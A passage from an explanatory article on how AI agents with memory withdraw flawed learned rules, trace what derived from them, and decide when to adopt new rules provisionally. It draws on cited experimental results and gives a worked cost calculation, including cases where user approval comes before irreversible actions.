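| Add lessons without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
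| Keep the original episodes and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The model scored 38.6% with no memory, so even the rewritten lessons helped somewhat. But deleting lessons worked much better than rewriting them. Hiding the earlier lessons also helped, probably because the model couldn't carry their mistakes into new lessons. To correct a rule, the model should therefore write a new one from the original episodes instead of editing the old wording again.

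### Withdrawing a rule completely

The agent needs a link from each rule to the original episodes behind it, and it needs to keep old versions of its rules. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, a single update merged 50 stored lessons into one, and a model using the stored lessons dropped from solving 37 of 48 household tasks to 24. Restoring the previous version would have reversed the drop immediately.

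Each version of a rule should have its own evidence. Zhang and colleagues traced the top-rated rule in a run of ExpeL, the system that lets a model vote on its rules. The rule began with 28 votes as advice about examining an object with a lamp. After repeated edits, it had 99 votes but had become generic advice to prefer actions that advance the current goal. The software never reset the count, so most of the votes were for wording that no longer existed.

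When something goes wrong, it may be unclear which rule to withdraw. SafeEvolve treats every skill the agent retrieved as at fault, so it removes useful ones too. A more precise method is to remove one rule and run the same tasks again. Zhang and colleagues did this with an online shopping agent that had eight stored procedures. One told it to keep paging through search results until a suitable item appeared, without defining "suitable". Removing that procedure raised the number of successful purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50 with one model and from 18 to 23 with another, though they ran each version only once.

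The trial should include other kinds of task, because removing a rule can make an agent worse at one task and better at another. When Cloos and colleagues erased a throwing technique from one agent's notes, the agent took 19 minutes to throw a block onto the island's highest point, up from 60 seconds. But in a separate test it got more objects up there than before, probably because it went back to placing them by hand.

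Deleting the rule may still leave its effects behind. Suppose a team learns that server outages, not stale files, caused its failed deployments, and it deletes the cache rule. By then, the agent may have added a cache clear to its deployment skill and written a summary that calls the build tool unreliable. Ding and colleagues found that existing systems usually correct or delete one entry without rechecking the summaries and skills derived from it. A complete withdrawal would take four steps:

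1. Suspend the rule, so that it stops affecting new tasks.
2. Follow the links from the rule to everything derived from it, and keep only what has enough support without the rule.
3. Mark the episodes recorded while the rule was in force, so that the agent doesn't count them as independent evidence for it.
4. List the actions the agent took because of the rule, reverse those it can, and tell the user about the rest.

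The third step guards against the error reproduction that Wang and colleagues described. The fourth is possible only if the agent recorded which rules it relied on when it acted. Ding and colleagues point out that the common tests of agents' actions don't check for such a record, so developers have little incentive to add one.

### When to adopt a rule provisionally

If an agent can withdraw a rule this thoroughly, it can put the rule into force before the evidence is complete. During a trial period, the agent would apply the rule to one project and check a sample of the results. The rule would lapse unless those checks supported it. The alternative is to set stricter requirements for adopting the rule.

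Suppose half of all candidates like the rule the agent uses 50 times a day are sound, and a gate catches 80% of the flawed ones but rejects 10% of the sound ones. Each sound rule saves 5,000 minutes over 100 days, so rejecting sound rules loses an average of 250 minutes per candidate. If the agent would otherwise find a flaw after two days, the gate prevents an average loss of only 44 minutes per candidate, and provisional adoption is better. If the agent would find it after 30 days, the gate prevents 660 minutes of loss and is clearly worthwhile. The break-even point is about 11 days, or longer if running the gate takes much time.

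The break-even point also depends on how many of the candidate rules are sound. If only one in ten is, it falls to little more than a day. An agent that often draws bad lessons therefore needs a gate even if its owner corrects mistakes quickly.

This calculation doesn't apply to irreversible actions, because it assumes that someone can repair each error in 20 minutes. If the flawed rule sometimes sends a password to the wrong address and nobody notices for two days, it will have caused about ten leaks, and withdrawing it won't undo them. The chance of at least one leak on the first day is 99.5%, so the tests and the user's approval have to come before the rule is first used.

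The agent can sometimes make a rule safe to try by making its action reversible. A rule for deleting old emails could start by moving them to a folder for 30 days, so the user has time to find any they want to keep. If the agent can't make an action reversible, it can list what it would have done and leave the action to the user until the rule has proved reliable.
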